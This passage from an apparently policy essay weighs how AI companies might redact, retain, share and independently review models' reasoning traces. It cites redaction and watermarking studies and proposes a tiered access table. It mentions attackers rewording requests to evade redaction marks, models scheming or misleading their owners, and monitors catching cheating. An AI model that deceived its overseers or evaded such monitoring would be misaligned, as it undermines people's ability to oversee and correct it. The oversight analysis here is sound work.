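Anthropic began marking redactions in 2025, and its API still labels reasoning that the company removed for safety. California's SB 53 requires companies to describe and justify cuts in their published safety documents, but not in reasoning traces. Marking a cut takes almost no effort. Without a mark, a developer who sees a gap in the logic can't tell whether the model skipped a step or the company removed it.

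A mark also helps attackers, because they can keep rewording a request until the mark disappears. The company could reduce this problem by using the same visible mark for hazards, private data and trade secrets. It would record the reason where only a reviewer can see it. Ordinary readers would still know that something is missing, but they wouldn't know which of these reasons applied.

Redaction is harder than marking. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) tested redaction on the traces of AI agents doing 75 specialized tasks, such as analyzing DNA sequences and calibrating control systems. The agents had private "skill" files of formulas, thresholds and checks, and their traces revealed much of the files' contents. The researchers used a model to rewrite the traces without the private details, then measured how much other agents could learn from each version. The results below are averages for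 six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| What the second agent had | Share of the task steps it completed |
|---|---|
| No help | 68.0% |
| The private skill files | 76.5% |
| Instructions extracted from raw traces | 73.5% |
| Instructions extracted from redacted traces | 67.5% |

The redacted traces gave no advantage, but they kept between 91.0 and 96.6 percent of the evidence an auditor would want, such as the final answers and the names of the tools the agent used. This is the best evidence so far that a company can remove selected content from a trace and leave the rest usable.

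It would be difficult to do the same for hazards. Xu and colleagues gave the rewriting model a list of exactly what to protect, which another model had drafted from the skill files and people had cleaned up. When they put Claude Opus 4.6's traces through a general rewrite without the list, the traces passed on 51.6 percent of the skill files' benefit by the same method. A company can list its own trade secrets but not everything dangerous that a model might write. It could prepare lists for the worst subjects, such as particular toxins, but those lists would themselves be hazardous.

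Even with its list, the method left 29.4 percent of the protected details in place. That was too little for the traces to be useful for learning the task, but the details left in a recipe might include the one quantity that matters. More traces also helped. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 49.8 percent of the tasks with no help and 52.5 percent with eight redacted traces. Javaheri and colleagues' work on distillation suggests that a rival with many thousands of traces might recover considerably more.

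For now, a company would do better to withhold a flagged trace completely, mark it as withheld and offer a summary than to rely on software to remove only the hazardous sentences. It could limit partial redaction to text that a person will check before publication, such as excerpts in an incident report.

### Customers and evaluators who can read everything

Several people have proposed giving different readers different levels of access to a model's reasoning. *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) suggested tiers for academic, business and general users, and *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argued that businesses with critical applications should get full traces. Anthropic tried a simple version when it told customers who needed Claude 4's full reasoning to contact its sales team.

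The flu researchers abandoned a similar idea because nobody could decide in time who would qualify, who would choose the readers or how to send them the text. These questions are much easier for an AI company. It already has contracts with its customers, can verify their identities, and can display a trace on its own servers without letting anyone download it. It also doesn't need dozens of governments to agree.

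OpenAI already vets customers for sensitive work through *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a program for people doing lawful, authorized security work. Participants must stay within an approved scope and may not extend their access to outside customers. The program doesn't cover reasoning traces, but the same conditions would suit them. For example, the insurer could read its own app's traces to find faults but could not show them to car owners.

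The companies also let some partners distill their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) mentions that developers may authorize distillation to adapt a model to a specialized field such as the life sciences. A company willing to do that for a partner could surely let a hospital read the reasoning traces from its own requests.

Vetting takes staff time and is hardest on small customers. A bank can fill in forms and wait a month, but a student with a broken agent probably won't. The company can also refuse a critic or a competitor and call it a safety decision. And a vetted customer can still leak the reasoning, through carelessness or a stolen password.

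Xu and colleagues tested a way to track such leaks. They inserted harmless behaviors into reasoning traces, such as a fixed action at the start of a task, and checked whether models trained on the traces had learned them. The simplest behaviors appeared in 93.6 to 100 percent of test runs, with false alarms in at most 1.9 percent. Subtler ones, designed to follow only an error or a tool result, appeared in 16.4 to 32.2 percent. The tests used two small student models, and the researchers warn against treating a match as proof of ownership.

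A watermark of this kind also adds something to the trace that was not part of the model's reasoning. That may not matter to a developer looking for an instruction the model misread, but it would be unacceptable in evidence about an incident, so evaluators and investigators should get the original trace.

METR, Apollo Research and AISI have all worked with reasoning text from closed models, so secure access for evaluators is possible. Apollo also wants outsiders to examine how a model developed during training, including its attempts at tasks and the rewards it received. It argues that testing the finished model won't be enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model hides its aims. Training records are probably the most commercially sensitive traces a company has, so the company would want evaluators to read them on its premises.

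The main weakness of this access is that it depends on the company's goodwill, as the Hugging Face investigators acknowledged. A legal right of access would help. So would a contract that requires the company to give a reason when it objects to a passage and lets someone else decide whether the reason is good enough.

### Keeping the original and releasing it later

An investigator can't recover a trace by asking the model again, so someone has to keep it. *The Reasoning Tokens Your Product View Never Surfaces* (2026), an engineer's blog post, recommends that teams keep a short structured summary of the reasoning for every request. They would keep the raw text only when there was a warning sign, such as a user complaint, an answer that contradicted a tool's result, or a reasoning token count above the model's median for that kind of work. For customers with strict audit requirements, teams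 would keep everything and charge for it.

This is practical advice for a team that runs an open-weight model. A team that uses a closed model has no raw text to keep, so the provider would have to store it. Storage isn't a serious obstacle. A trace of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of English text, so a million traces would take about 40 gigabytes.

Privacy is a much bigger problem. The traces would contain a lot of customers' personal data, and some businesses choose a provider because it promises not to store anything. For these customers, the provider could return the encrypted trace, as it does now, and promise to decrypt it for an investigator if the customer agrees. But the provider would have to keep old keys for years, and a customer with something to hide could delete the trace.

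An agent that successfully misleads its owner may not trigger any of the warning signs, so a company that keeps only suspicious traces could delete that agent's traces before anyone knows they matter. Keeping every trace for a fixed period would be safer for agents that can move money or change important systems.

Delayed release has a precedent in AI. OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, at first gave its larger version only to researchers who asked by email, then released it to everyone several months later. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 to show that the delay was futile. One of them pointed out that researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software flaw. But Shevlane and Dafoe's argument applies here too, because a month is useful when a maker is writing a fix, and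 people can't quickly learn to distrust everything they read.

Delaying the release of reasoning traces protects against copying better than against some hazards. A method for making a poison is still dangerous after five years, but an old model's reasoning loses most of its commercial value once free models perform as well, which now takes months. A company could therefore publish a large set of raw traces when it retires a model, after removing anything hazardous, for researchers to study how reasoning changes from one model to the next.

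The company should use traces from its own test questions, because customers never agreed to have theirs published. It might find that an old trace reveals how to jailbreak a newer model trained in a similar way. It could also keep postponing the release, since nobody would enforce the date. Project Zero can publish a flaw when its deadline passes, whether or not the software's maker agrees, but outsiders couldn't publish traces that only the company holds.

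### Checking the company's decisions

A company that withholds a trace is usually the only one that knows whether its reason is good. Paul Keim suggested that a neutral third party could manage the botulinum data, and the same idea would work for traces. If a company refused a customer's or evaluator's request, a reviewer with no stake in the business could read the trace and decide whether the stated reason was true.

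Redwood Research has similarly proposed that outsiders verify reports of how much reasoning the companies' most capable models can do without writing it down. The outsiders wouldn't have to see how any model works. Redwood thinks interviews with employees might be enough, as long as employees could also tell the outsiders in confidence if the company was misleading them. A reviewer of withheld traces could read the traces directly instead of relying on interviews, because one trace reveals far less than a model's design.

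Reviewers could check only a sample of decisions. In the invented example, the filter withholds 10,940 traces per million, and 91 percent of them are harmless. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of 200 withheld traces would need about 17 hours, and would learn fairly accurately how often the company withholds traces without cause. The same method wouldn't show how many hazardous traces get through, because only about one in 20,000 of the traces shown is hazardous. The reviewer would instead have to plant known hazards and count how many the filter misses.

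Someone would have to give the reviewers their authority. The US biosecurity board had no legal power over the flu papers but was influential, mostly because the government and the journals chose to listen. A company might ignore a similar board if its advice were expensive to follow. Britain's AISI has the expertise but doesn't seek to impose requirements, although the good practice it wants to help develop could later inform formal technical standards. Reviewers also need some protection from the temptation to be too cautious, because approving a refusal is always safer for them than releasing something that later causes harm.

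The easiest reform is to publish tests of how accurate the summaries are. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* criticized the lack of tools for checking a summary against the full trace. The companies have both texts, so they could make the comparison now without revealing anything dangerous.

They could start with the tests OpenAI has released for measuring monitorability. A company could give the same monitor the raw traces, then only the summaries, and publish both scores. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the monitor scored 0.72 with the raw traces. If it caught only 50 percent of cheating with the summaries and cleared 80 percent of honest work, its score would fall to 0.40, and customers would know roughly how much they were missing. The company could also plant a mistake in the reasoning and check whether the summary mentions it.

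The industry has accepted the general idea. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends developing standards for monitorability, and warns that commercial pressure could contribute to the loss of the insight that traces give into a model's reasoning. The most obvious risk to summary tests is that a company tunes its summarizer to do well on the published questions. It might also change the summarizer's instructions a week after the test. Outsiders should therefore choose some of the questions and keep them secret, and the company should repeat the test whenever it changes the summarizer.

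### What each audience should see

The table below sets out a policy that addresses both hazards and copying. It withholds raw traces from anonymous users, because per-account limits can't stop a copier with thousands of accounts. This is a real loss for honest users, and only the danger of copying justifies it. A company that wasn't worried about copying could give users in the first row the access listed in the second.

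| Audience | What they should see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an account | A summary on request, with a mark wherever the company has removed something | The company publishes accuracy tests for its summaries |
| Developers whose identity the company has verified | A limited number of raw traces from their own requests, except those the filter flags | They may not train models on the traces, and can appeal if the company refuses access |
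| Vetted specialists, such as security teams | Raw traces from their own requests, including hazardous details within an approved subject | They may not pass the traces on, and the company logs what they read |
| Outside evaluators | Every raw trace that bears on their question, including some from training | They read on a secure system, and the company must justify each cut to their published report |
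| Regulators and incident investigators | The retained originals, including anything the company removed for other readers | The law gives them access and requires them to protect the traces |
| The public | Counts of withheld traces by reason, and screened raw traces from retired models | An outside reviewer checks the counts, and the company commits to a release date |
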